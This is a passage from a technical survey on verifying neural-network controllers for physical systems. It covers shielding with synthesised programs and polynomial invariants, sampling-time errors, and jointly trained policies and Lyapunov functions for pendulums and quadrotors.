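Bridges are still useful when a bounding tool can't do the reasoning about the plant. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) considers a car that a network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. The wind can shift by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor can be wrong by at most 0.25. The paper uses a condition on the network that was derived by hand from these assumptions. If the current reading p and the previous reading q are both within 3.25 of the centre of the road, the change in sideways velocity must be within 1.25 of −2p + q. This target equals −p − (p − q), so it counteracts both the car's offset and its latest drift. Like the bridge for the counter, the condition relates the network's action to its observations.

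A network verifier checks the condition for the network in use. A proof assistant then proves that any function that meets the condition keeps the car on the road forever. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the network and repeat only the first check. Daggitt and colleagues carried out the proof for the car in four proof assistants and used the same two-part method for a medical device governed by a differential equation. With this method, a person has to find the condition, whereas the algorithm for the maze builds its bridge automatically.

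## An inverted pendulum: a verified simple program that guards the network

In the maze, the network itself had to keep the object inside the candidate box. A designer can instead find an invariant for a much simpler policy and restrict the network to actions that keep the system inside it. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* because they found the network verifiers then available ineffective for proofs over unlimited time. Their method treats the network as a black box, fits a short program to its actions, and proves an invariant for the plant under that program. At run time, the system applies the network's action only if the next state will lie in the invariant.

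The main example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller must keep upright. Its state consists of the angle η from the vertical and the angular velocity ω. In the first version, η starts within 20 degrees of zero and ω within 20 degrees per second of zero, and a state is unsafe if either reaches 90.

### Fitting a program to the network

The user supplies a sketch, which is a formula with unknown numbers. For the pendulum it is a = θ₁η + θ₂ω, where a is the control action. A random search fills in θ = (θ₁, θ₂), starting from zero. In each round it draws a random direction δ and simulates two variants of the program, one with θ + νδ and one with θ − νδ, where ν is a small number. Each variant gets a score D, which rises as the program's actions come closer to the network's and drops sharply if the simulation enters an unsafe state. The search then moves θ towards the better variant:

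θ ← θ + α · (D₊ − D₋)/ν · δ,

where α is a learning rate. The comparison uses the states that the program visits, so the program learns what the network would do in situations that the program itself gets into. For the pendulum the search found

a = −12.05η − 5.87ω,

which pushes left when the rod leans right or is falling to the right.

A linear program can balance the rod, but the network helps find it. When Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear policy directly, with actions limited to between −1 and 1, neither reinforcement learning nor random search produced a safe one. With a trained network as a guide, the search quickly found a linear program that met the same limit.

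### Three polynomial conditions

The candidate invariant is the set where a polynomial E is at most 0. For the pendulum, E contains every product of powers of η and ω up to degree 4, each with an unknown coefficient:

E = c₀η⁴ + c₁η³ω + c₂η²ω² + … + c₁₄.

The coefficients have to satisfy three conditions:

1. E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
2. E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
3. E(s') − E(s) ≤ 0 for every step from s to s' under the program.

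Condition 3 is stronger than an invariant requires. It would be enough for E(s') ≤ 0 to hold whenever E(s) ≤ 0, and E could rise and fall inside the set. But the stronger condition makes the search much easier. Once the program is fixed, s' is a known polynomial in s, so the unknown coefficients appear in all three conditions only as multipliers of known expressions. If two lists of coefficients satisfy the conditions, their average does too. The acceptable lists therefore form a convex set, which standard optimisation methods can search efficiently.

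There remains the problem of proving that a polynomial is never negative. Deciding this is hard in general, but a polynomial that equals a sum of squares obviously qualifies. Take the plant x' = 1.5x + u from the earlier example, with the linear program u = −x and an actuator strong enough to carry it out. The closed loop is x' = 0.5x. Starting states have x² ≤ 2.25 and unsafe states have x² > 9. For E = x² − 4, three identities prove the conditions:

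- E = (x² − 9) + 5, which is positive on the unsafe states,
- −E = (2.25 − x²) + 1.75, which is positive on the starting states,
- E(x) − E(0.5x) = 0.75x², which is a square.

In general, to show that a polynomial p is nonnegative wherever κ ≥ 0, the solver looks for sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ with p = σ₀ + σ₁κ. It writes each sum of squares as mᵀQm, where m lists products of the variables and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Matching coefficients gives linear equations in the entries of the matrices, and semidefinite programming can find matrices that satisfy both these equations and the eigenvalue condition.

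An invariant may exist even if the search fails, because some polynomials are nonnegative without being sums of squares, and the solver can only try σ's up to a fixed degree. Raising the degree can help. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, cite a theorem by Putinar that, under a technical condition, every polynomial that is strictly positive on a bounded region has such a decomposition if the degree is high enough. But the amount of computation grows quickly. A full polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables and 7,315 in 18.

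### Covering the starting states piece by piece

A single linear program may not be safe from every starting state. A failed sum-of-squares search produces no violating state to learn from, so Zhu and colleagues instead use a starting state that no proof covers yet as the counterexample.

The algorithm picks a starting state that no stored invariant covers and fits a program for all the starting states in a box around it. At first the box is large enough to contain the whole starting region. If the solver finds no invariant, the algorithm halves the box and fits a new program. Once a proof succeeds, the algorithm stores the program with its invariant and uses an SMT solver to check whether any starting state is still outside all the stored invariants. The loop ends when none remains, but it may run forever because the boxes have no minimum size.

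The result is a list of programs P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ with invariants φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ. At each step the combined program finds the first φᵢ that contains the current state and applies Pᵢ. The union of these sets is an invariant of the combined program, because Eᵢ cannot rise under Pᵢ, so the next state is again in φᵢ and hence in the union. The union contains every starting state because the loop has ended, and no unsafe state because none of the φᵢ contains one.

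If the state has meanwhile entered a set earlier on the list, the combined program switches to that set's program. It can never switch to a later one, so a list of n programs allows at most n − 1 switches.

### The Duffing oscillator

The Duffing oscillator, for which Zhu and colleagues publish the programs and their polynomials in full, shows how two programs work together:

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −0.6y − x − x³ + a.

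It starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and neither may leave the range from −5 to 5. The algorithm first picked the state (−0.46, −0.36) and found the program P₁ = 0.39x − 1.41y with

E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680.

At the starting state (2.249, 2) this polynomial is about +1129, so the state lies outside φ₁. The algorithm used it as the next counterexample and found P₂ = 0.88x − 2.34y with

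E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619.

Here (2.249, 2) gives about −164, so φ₂ contains it. The two sets together cover the starting region.

φ₁ does not contain this state, so the combined program uses P₂, which outputs −2.70. The rates of change are then 2 for x and −17.53 for y, so after 0.01 seconds the state is about (2.269, 1.825). E₂ drops, as condition 3 requires, to about −181. After 39 steps the state enters φ₁ near (2.04, −2.15), and the program uses P₁ from then on.

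The printed coefficients have only one decimal place, so they illustrate the proof but cannot replace it. E₁ is only −1.2 at the corner (−2.5, −2) of the starting region, and rounding could change that value by several units. The printed E₁ is also negative at the unsafe state (0, −40). Adding a y⁴ term with coefficient 0.02, which would round to zero, is enough to correct this.

### Guarding the network

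The proof concerns the program, and the network may behave differently. Zhu and colleagues therefore run the two together with a guard, which they call a shield. At every step the guard

1. predicts the next state under the network's action,
2. applies that action if the predicted state is in the invariant,
3. otherwise applies the program's action.

If the current state is in the invariant, the next one is too, because either the guard has just checked that it is or the proof for the program guarantees it. This holds for any network, whatever its size and however badly it is trained.

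The guard leaves the network considerable freedom, because it lets E₂ rise as long as E₂ doesn't pass 0. For example, E₂ is −6.6 at the corner (2.5, 2) of the Duffing oscillator's starting region. The program would output −2.48 there, but the guard accepts any push up to about 14, because E₂ would still be at most 0 one step later.

This arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, an older design from control engineering. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a monitor that switches between an untrusted high-performance controller and a simple safe one. Engineers have to design a new switching rule for each Simplex system, whereas the method of Zhu and colleagues uses the invariant as the rule.

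### Results on 15 systems

With the angle limit at 90 degrees, the guard never interrupted the pendulum's network. Zhu and colleagues then lowered the limit to 23 degrees, and the algorithm needed three linear programs to cover the starting states. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the network alone failed 60 times. With the guard it never failed, and the guard intervened only 65 times in five million decisions.

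The researchers tested 15 systems with 2 to 18 state variables. In seven of them, including a satellite and a model of blood sugar control, the network never failed and the guard never intervened. The table shows the other eight. The last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settles.

| System | Variables | Failures without guard | Interventions | Extra running time | Guarded network | Program alone |
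|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
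| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The guard prevented every failure. The guarded network also settled faster than the program alone in all 15 systems, which is the reason to keep the network once a safe program exists.

The network for the 18-variable oscillator was poor. It kept steering the system towards the unsafe region, and the guard corrected almost 2% of its decisions. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of these corrections prevented an unsafe decision. The other 26%, roughly 24,000, were unnecessary, because a guard overrides any action that leads out of the known invariant, even if the system could have recovered from outside it.

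A polynomial of higher degree can describe a larger invariant and so reduce such interventions, but it takes longer to find and evaluate. For the pendulum, the solver found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours, and going from degree 4 to degree 8 cut the interventions from 40,542 to 30,787. For the self-driving car, the same change cut them by only 4%, while the extra running time rose from 7% to 27%. For the platoon of eight cars, the solver took 173 seconds at degree 2 and 540 seconds at degree 4, and it did not finish at degree 8. With 16 variables, a full polynomial of degree 8 has 735,471 coefficients. The intervention counts here are far higher than those in the table, and Zhu and colleagues do not explain the difference, so only the comparison between degrees is informative.

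The guarantee covers only the guarded system. The pendulum's network is as unsafe as before, and the 60 failures return if the guard is removed or runs on a computer too slow to answer in time. In the maze, the proof was about the network itself, and nothing had to run alongside it. The pendulum's guarantee also depends on the guard's prediction, which comes from a model of the plant with a fixed time step.

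### Treating continuous motion as discrete steps

A real pendulum moves continuously, while its controller updates the action at intervals and holds it constant between updates. Zhu and colleagues compute the next state by Euler's method, s' = s + t·f(s, a), which assumes that the rates of change stay constant during the step t. They acknowledge in a footnote that this can be a poor approximation for highly nonlinear systems.

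The computed state at the end of a step may be wrong. Consider dx/dt = x + u with u = −5x, where the controller holds u for half a second. Euler's method gives x' = x + 0.5(x − 5x) = −x, so every interval centered at zero appears to be invariant. The exact solution is x' = (5 − 4e^0.5)x, or about −1.59x, so a nonzero state moves further from zero at every step and eventually leaves any bounded interval.

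The error shrinks roughly with the square of the step size. After the Duffing oscillator's 0.01-second step from (2.249, 2), the true state differs from the computed one by about 0.001 in each coordinate. This changes E₂ by about 0.6, in the safe direction, compared with a drop of 16.5 during the step. But condition 3 only requires that E does not rise, so a proof may pass at states where E barely falls and the error is larger than the drop. A sound proof needs a margin that exceeds the error everywhere. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) keeps Euler's method but builds such a margin into the conditions, using bounds on how fast the functions vary and on the error of the learned plant model.

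The state can leave the safe set between steps, even when an exact formula gives the state at the end of each step. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (Schutz, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) shows this for an object whose acceleration is the control input, with position, velocity and acceleration all limited to between −10 and 10. Suppose the object starts at position 10 with velocity 5, and the controller acts every 1.5 seconds. An acceleration of −6.67 brings it back to position 10 at the end of the step with velocity −5, from which it can easily come to rest inside the limits. A check made only at the ends of steps would therefore count the starting state as safe, even though the object is at 11.9, outside the position limit, after 0.75 seconds.

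As a result, the largest controlled invariant set for steps of 1.5 seconds contains the one for steps of 0.5 seconds, although a controller that reacts more often should be able to protect more states. The slower model doesn't check for violations between its steps. Schutz and colleagues therefore require that a single constant action keep the state in the set at several consecutive finer time steps. Sets that meet this requirement shrink as the action is held longer, as expected. To account for the real continuous motion, the method adds a disturbance that represents model and discretisation errors, but someone has to supply its bounds.

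Chaubey and colleagues derive a margin from the curvature of the barrier function. Let T be the time for which the controller holds its action, and let K be an upper bound on the second time derivative of E during that time. At each update, with E ≤ 0, their filter accepts only actions for which

dE/dt ≤ −γE − KT/2,

where γ is a positive constant with γT ≤ 1. After a time τ within the step, E can then be at most

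(1 − γτ)·E(0) − ½Kτ(T − τ).

Neither term can be positive, so E stays at or below 0 throughout the step, not only at its end. Deep inside the set, where E is very negative, the rule allows E to rise quickly. Near the boundary, E must fall by a safety margin that grows with T.

Chaubey and colleagues remove another approximation. Sum-of-squares methods need polynomials, but a pendulum's equations contain a sine, which Zhu and colleagues replaced with a Taylor polynomial. A cubic one is off by about 0.0001 at 23 degrees and by 0.075 at 90. Chaubey and colleagues instead treat s = sin η and c = cos η as additional state variables, with ds/dt = cω, dc/dt = −sω and the constraint s² + c² = 1, which makes the equations polynomial and exact. The proof has to use continuous time because an Euler step of length t would break the constraint by turning s² + c² into 1 + ω²t².

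For a turning vehicle with five state variables, the exact equations gave an invariant that covered 55.9% of sampled states after 5.9 minutes of computation. The finest piecewise approximation tested covered 51.1% after 32.8 minutes. In 500 simulations with an obstacle, both filters kept the vehicle safe, but it reached its goal 500 times with the exact equations and 92 times with the approximation. A variant joins several polynomials, as the method of Zhu and colleagues does, and covered more than 99% of the samples with seven polynomials.

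This guarantee has two gaps. The simulations used a numerical estimate of K instead of a proven bound. The filter also has to find an acceptable action at every update, and there is no proof that one always exists, although one did in all the simulations. The guard of Zhu and colleagues can always fall back on the program's action, which comes with a proof, though only for the Euler model.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids time steps by using a logical proof system in which the plant follows its differential equation for any length of time up to the next control decision. In its example, a train may accelerate only if it could do so for a whole control cycle and still brake before the end of its permitted track. The proof covers every instant of the journey, but an expert has to write the invariant and guide the proof.

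For networks without a guard, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the continuous motion while the network's action is held constant, but only for a finite time.

### When the plant or its surroundings change

A guard with an outdated model can approve dangerous actions. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated vehicle that drives to a goal among ten round obstacles. Its guard keeps the distance to each obstacle larger than the braking distance mv²/(2F), where m is the mass, v the speed towards the obstacle and F the braking force. If the brakes wear and F falls from 2 to 1, the real braking distance doubles, but the guard still uses the old one.

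As expected, collisions occurred mainly when the researchers reduced the braking force or increased the mass without updating the guard's parameters. Updating the parameters eliminated the collisions throughout the tested range, without retraining the network. But the guard received the correct values directly from the simulator. On a real vehicle, someone would first have to notice and measure the wear.

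Zhu and colleagues had already shown that a new guard takes less time to make than a new network. When they made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, the old network failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. They computed a new program and invariant in 581 seconds, and these prevented all of the failures. Training one of the larger networks in this test took at least 1,500 seconds.

But when they placed a new obstacle in the self-driving car's way, the guard had to intervene 108,320 times because the network kept steering toward it. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, regard so many interventions as a reason to repair the policy once instead of correcting it repeatedly. Their method draws a box around the new obstacle and looks for a new barrier function inside the box. If it can't find one that works with the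 old policy, it also changes the policy, but only inside the box.

Joining the pieces is harder here than for the programs of Zhu and colleagues, whose invariants need not fit together because each one keeps the system inside it without help from the others. Here, a system that passes through the box crosses from the area of one barrier function into that of another and back, so the method must bound both functions over all possible crossings and show that no crossing can raise the value above 0. In tests on four systems with five new obstacles, the repair always succeeded and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, the repair was 17.3 times faster. The repaired policies received 16.2% less reward than the originals.

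The proof treats smaller deviations from the model, such as gusts of wind or a bend in the road, as disturbances, and condition 3 then has to hold for every disturbance within given bounds. Zhu and colleagues propose to estimate these bounds at run time by fitting a normal distribution to observations. But a normal distribution has no largest value, so bounds estimated this way can support only a statement about probabilities. At 100 steps per second, even a bound of four standard deviations would be exceeded about once every three minutes.

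Feng and colleagues make that statement explicit. If the train's response to its controls is uncertain, their guard starts with cautious bounds and tightens them as noisy measurements come in, and their proof accounts for the chance that a bound is wrong. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, goes further and learns the whole plant model from data. Goodall's guard lets the network take the system outside the invariant set if a linear backup policy could, with high probability, bring it back within a fixed number of steps without passing through an unsafe state. This gives the network more freedom than the rule of Zhu and colleagues, which never lets the state leave the invariant. But someone must supply the backup policy and its invariant set, which Zhu and colleagues compute automatically when the plant is known.

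## A planar quadrotor: learning a policy and its Lyapunov function together

In the pendulum example, a simple guard program kept the system safe, and the network itself was not verified. A designer can instead train the network so that it can be verified directly. The learner adjusts a policy π and a Lyapunov function V together, and a verifier then proves that a level set of V is invariant under π. Researchers often test such methods on a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its six state variables are horizontal position, height, tilt and their rates of change.

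### Turning a level set into a condition on a box

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, whereas the level sets of a learned function can have any shape. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore choose a box B around the equilibrium and consider the part of the level set that lies inside it:

S = {x in B : V(x) < ρ}.

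The verifier has to prove that every state x in B, with next state x', meets at least one of two conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ ρ.
2. x' is in B, and V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1.

This makes S invariant. If x is in S, then V(x) < ρ, so the first condition fails and the second must hold. Then x' is in B, and V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ, so x' is in S. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the system converges to the equilibrium, the only state where V is zero. The same argument shows that the set of states in B with V(x) ≤ c is invariant for every c below ρ.

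The factor makes the certified region smaller, as the one-dimensional system x' = 1.5x + u from the first section shows. Take B = [−3, 3], V = x² and κ = 0.19, so that |x| has to shrink by at least a tenth at every step. The second condition then holds for |x| ≤ 5/3, which allows ρ = 25/9. The largest invariant is [−2, 2], but the condition excludes the states near its ends because V barely falls there. A smaller κ would recover most of them.

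Earlier methods required V to fall at every state in B, including those outside S. With V = x², no policy can meet that requirement in the example, because the actuator is limited to 1, so a system at 2.5 moves to at least 2.75. A large box for a drone contains similar states. If the box ends 0.75 metres to the right of the hover point, a drone at 0.74 metres moving right at 4 metres per second will be outside it a hundredth of a second later. When Yang and colleagues imposed the older requirement on the quadrotor, a search always found violations during training.

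The clause "x' is in B" is necessary because V can fall while the state leaves the box. Suppose x' = −0.9x, V = x², B = [−1, 2] and ρ = 4. The state 1.9 moves to −1.71, and V falls from 3.61 to 2.92. But −1.71 is outside B. The verifier has checked nothing there, and there may be a wall.

Older methods tried to avoid this by choosing ρ so small that the level set did not reach the edge of B, which can leave most of the box uncertified. Yang and colleagues give the example x' = 0.9x in the plane, with V the squared distance from the origin and B the square with sides at ±1. The older choice certifies a disc of area 3.14, while the two conditions above certify the whole square. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball fills only 8% of the cube. A small ρ also does not guarantee invariance, because a learned V may be low again somewhere outside B and the system can jump there in a single step.

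The verifier splits B into pieces, as in the maze. Pieces well outside the level set pass on the first condition alone. Yang and colleagues find the largest ρ that works by bisection, repeating the whole check for each value they try.

### The extra condition in continuous time

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, treat the quadrotor as a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)). They use two constants, c₁ < c₂, and require that

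1. ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 at every state in B with V(x) between c₁ and c₂,
2. f(x, π(x)) · n < 0 at every state on a wall of B with V(x) ≤ c₂, where n points straight out of the box.

Together they apply a strict form of Nagumo's condition to the set of states in B with V(x) ≤ c₂. The first covers the surface V = c₂, and the second covers the walls. For example, a state on the wall 0.75 metres to the right of the hover point can belong to the set only if the drone is moving left.

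The two conditions also make the smaller set {V ≤ c₁} invariant, and every trajectory from the larger set enters it in finite time. The α,β-CROWN tutorial slightly strengthens the first condition by requiring V to fall at a rate of at least κV. Trajectories then reach the smaller set within time ln(c₂/c₁)/κ.

### The drone and its networks

Two rotors produce the thrusts u₁ and u₂. With x for horizontal position, y for height and θ for tilt, the equations of motion are

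m · d²x/dt² = −(u₁ + u₂) sin θ,
m · d²y/dt² = (u₁ + u₂) cos θ − mg,
I · d²θ/dt² = l(u₁ − u₂).

The drone weighs about half a kilogram. Each rotor can lift up to 1.25 times the drone's weight, and lifts half of it when hovering. Yang and colleagues use a discrete-time model with steps of 0.01 seconds. Their box allows up to 0.75 metres of movement in each direction, a tilt of up to 90 degrees, speeds of up to 4 metres per second along each axis and rotation of up to 3 radians per second. If the ground is well over a metre below the hover point, no state in the box is a crash. Any invariant inside the box then proves that every start within that invariant is safe.

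The policy uses a small network φ with two hidden layers of eight neurons. Its action is φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*, clipped to the rotors' limits, where x* is the hover state and u* the hover thrust. At x* the two φ terms cancel, so the policy outputs u*. If it did not, x* would not be an equilibrium, and a proof of convergence to it would be worthless. Li and colleagues found this fault in two earlier methods. One published controller for a point mass on a line applies a force of 0.37 at the target, where the force should be zero.

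The Lyapunov function for the quadrotor is quadratic:

V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*),

where I is now the identity matrix, ε is a small positive number and training chooses the matrix R. This V is zero at x* and positive everywhere else for any R, so the verifier only has to check how V changes. Its level sets are ellipsoids. For a pendulum and a path-following car, which have two state variables each, Yang and colleagues add a network to V, so that the level sets can take other shapes.

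### Training on counterexamples

Yang and colleagues measure how badly a state violates the conditions with

L(x) = ReLU(min(ReLU(F(x)) + c₀H(x'), ρ − V(x))).

Here F(x) = V(x') − (1 − κ)V(x), H(x') adds up how far each coordinate of x' lies outside B, and c₀ is a positive weight. The first term of the minimum is positive only if V falls too slowly or x' lies outside B, and the second is positive only if x is inside the level set. L is therefore zero unless both terms are positive.

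Training could make L zero almost everywhere by raising V above ρ at nearly all states, which would leave a tiny certified region. The training loss therefore contains a second term, the sum of ReLU(V(xᵢ)/ρ − 1) over a list of states xᵢ that the designer wants inside S. These states are first taken from a level set of a standard linear controller's Lyapunov function, and later ones can be taken from just outside the current region.

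Each round of training has three steps:

1. Follow the gradient of V downhill along the walls of B to estimate its lowest value there, and set ρ to a multiple of that value greater than 1. The level set then extends past the walls.
2. Start from random states in B and follow the gradient of L uphill to find violations.
3. Add these states to the training data, and adjust the policy and V to reduce the loss on all the data collected so far.

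A further penalty on large weights keeps the networks' outputs from changing too sharply when the state changes slightly, which makes tight bounds easier to compute. The gradient search can miss violations, but it takes little compute. Earlier methods called an SMT solver or a similar tool in every round, whereas Yang and colleagues run the verifier only after training.

For the quadrotor, training took 8 minutes and verification 1.1 hours. Yang and colleagues also certified a version in which the drone estimates its height and tilt from lidar distances. The state in this version has eight numbers because it includes the estimation errors. Training took 7.5 minutes and verification 8.9 hours.

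### Training on the verifier's bounds

Verification takes so long because the training loss looks only at single states. Two networks can agree at every state and still differ in how tightly a verifier can bound them. Take the plant x' = 1.5x + u on [−1, 1] and the policy u = −x, which gives x' = 0.5x. A network could also compute the same action as u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the verifier uses slope 0 for the lower lines, its upper bound for this second version is

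x' ≤ 1.5x + (1 − x)/2 = x + 0.5 ≤ 1.5,

although x' never exceeds 0.5. The bound fails to prove that [−1, 1] is invariant. A search for counterexamples finds nothing wrong with either version, so counterexample-guided training has no reason to prefer the first.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, put the bound itself into the loss. They define

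g(x) = min(ρ − V(x), ReLU(F(x)) + H(x')),

which is at most 0 exactly when x meets one of the two conditions. The training data D consists of boxes that together cover B. For each box b, bound propagation gives a guaranteed upper bound ḡ(b) on g, and a gradient search gives the largest value it can find, g*(b). The loss is

L = (1/|D|) Σ [ReLU(ḡ(b) + ε) + λ · ReLU(g*(b) + ε)] + L_size,

where the sum runs over all boxes in D and ε is a margin of 0.0001. Bound propagation consists of operations such as matrix multiplication, so the computer can differentiate ḡ with respect to the networks' weights and reduce it by gradient descent. The middle term, with a weight λ of only 0.0001, helps remove actual violations early.

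The last term keeps the region from collapsing. It draws n random states from B and, whenever too few of them have V below ρ, adds

L_size = (0.1/n) Σ ReLU(V(xᵢ) − ρ + ε).

The paper prints ρ and ε with the opposite signs, but its text describes this version. This term needs no linear controller as a guide, unlike the list of states that Yang and colleagues use.

Bounds over the whole of B would be far too loose to train on, so Shi and colleagues start with a coarse grid of boxes, 46,336 for the quadrotor. During training they halve each box whose bound is still positive, along whichever dimension gives the two halves the lowest combined loss. By the end of training, the quadrotor's grid had 29 million boxes, and the bounds verified 95.6% of them without further splitting. The verifier then splits the remaining boxes until it has verified them all.

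The table compares the two methods. Region sizes are volumes in the units of the state variables, so they are comparable only within a row. A dash means the comparison has no model from Yang and colleagues.

| System | State variables | Region, Yang | Region, Shi | Training, Yang | Training, Shi | Verification, Yang | Verification, Shi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 | 505 | 8.4 min | 1.7 min | 33 s | 1.8 s |
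| Path-following car | 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 12.4 min | 3.3 min | 39 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 7.3 min | 11.8 min | 94 s | 5.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | – | 1.35 | – | 48.7 min | – | 2.7 s |
| Take-off and landing drone | 6 | – | 47.0 | – | 1 h | – | 16 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 54.4 | 8.1 min | 1.5 h | 1.1 h | 49 s |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 min | 2.0 h | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |

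For the quadrotor, certified training moved most of the work from verification to training. The total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours, but the certified region became 16 times larger. With lidar, the total time fell from 9 hours to 2.8. The verifier had not finished the lidar case after 12 hours when the training boxes were not loaded, whereas it would have finished the ordinary quadrotor without them in 144 seconds.

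In the α,β-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues write that a quadrotor model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples, but they give no table or setup. The verification times reported by Shi and colleagues imply larger speedups: about 27 times for the ordinary quadrotor without the loaded boxes, 80 times with them, and 11 times for the lidar version. Models from certified training are clearly faster to verify, but how much faster depends on which models are compared. The newer models also have larger regions to prove, so the ratios do not isolate the effect of the training method.

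### Training on both sides of the boundary

Both methods above fix the box B before training, and the certified region cannot extend beyond it. The region Shi and colleagues certify for the pendulum already fills 88% of its box. Li and colleagues let the box grow during training, using a theorem by Vladimir Zubov to guide its growth.

An ordinary Lyapunov function certifies some part of the region of attraction. Zubov's theorem describes a function W that identifies all of it. W is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region of attraction, and approaches 1 at its edge. One such function is

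W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where the integral follows the trajectory from x for all future time, and a and p are positive constants. A trajectory that converges quickly has a small integral and a low W. If the trajectory never converges, the integral is infinite and W is 1. Along trajectories W satisfies

∇W(x) · f(x) = −a(1 + W(x))(1 − W(x))‖x‖ᵖ.

For example, the system dx/dt = −x + x³ converges to 0 exactly when it starts with |x| < 1. For a = 1 and p = 2, the integral is −½ ln(1 − x²), which gives W = x²/(2 − x²). This is 0 at the origin and reaches 1 at |x| = 1. The level set {W ≤ 0.9} is |x| ≤ 0.97, so a threshold near 1 captures almost the whole region.

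The first stage of training pushes a network V towards such a function, in three ways:

- **The loss.** It penalises violations of the equation above and differences between V and the integral formula. To avoid simulating each trajectory until it converges, Li and colleagues simulate only about 0.05 seconds and use V's own value at the end point for the rest.
- **The samples.** A gradient search picks some states inside the current estimate of the region and some where V is close to 1. If all samples lay outside, the region would tend to collapse, and if all lay inside, nothing would make it grow. Random sampling would draw almost only outside states, because even for the cart and pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the box.
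- **The box.** The learner regularly simulates trajectories from inside the region and enlarges the box to contain those that converge. A drone may swing far out before it returns, and a fixed box would count such a start as lost.

The second stage, counterexample-guided training, repairs the remaining violations without changing V much. Both stages are necessary. For the cart and pole and the quadrotor, counterexample-guided training alone never worked, and neither did two-stage training with random samples. After the first stage alone, all simulated trajectories converged, but a gradient search still found states where V rose.

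Verification is also harder, because the verifier must bound the product of V's gradient and the velocity. Li and colleagues added tighter bounds for the derivatives of the networks' activation functions. Their method also avoids the repeated runs that Yang and colleagues need to find ρ. When the verifier finds a state that violates the conditions, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude it. It doesn't have to recheck the pieces it has already proved, because the band between c₁ and c₂ only narrows.

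For systems with two state variables, verification took about 4 seconds, compared with between 2 minutes and 11 hours for the SMT solver dReal. Verifying the cart and pole took 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer. Li and colleagues obtained a pendulum region of 2,946, compared with 488 in their own run of Shi and colleagues' method. Part of this gain is less useful than it looks because the larger region repeats some physical positions. The model treats angles a full turn apart as different, and the older box already spans almost two turns each way.

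For the quadrotor, the new region has a volume of 6.6 million, about 150,000 times that of the region from certified training, or about seven times the width in each of the six dimensions. Li and colleagues have not proved that the conditions hold throughout this region, but a strong gradient search found no violation. They did prove, in 58 hours, that the smaller set {V ≤ 0.2} is invariant. This only required showing that V falls in a thin shell, where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001, and that no trajectory escapes through the walls. The proof shows that the drone never leaves the set, which is enough for safety, but not that it ends up hovering.

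They also trained a policy for a quadrotor in three dimensions, with 12 state variables. More than a million simulated trajectories from the learned region all converged, but longer gradient searches often still found violations of the Lyapunov condition, so the policy and its Lyapunov function failed even the weaker test.

### Building more structure into V

A learned V can have long, thin level sets that fit badly into a box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, limit how far its shape can stretch. Their best network has the form

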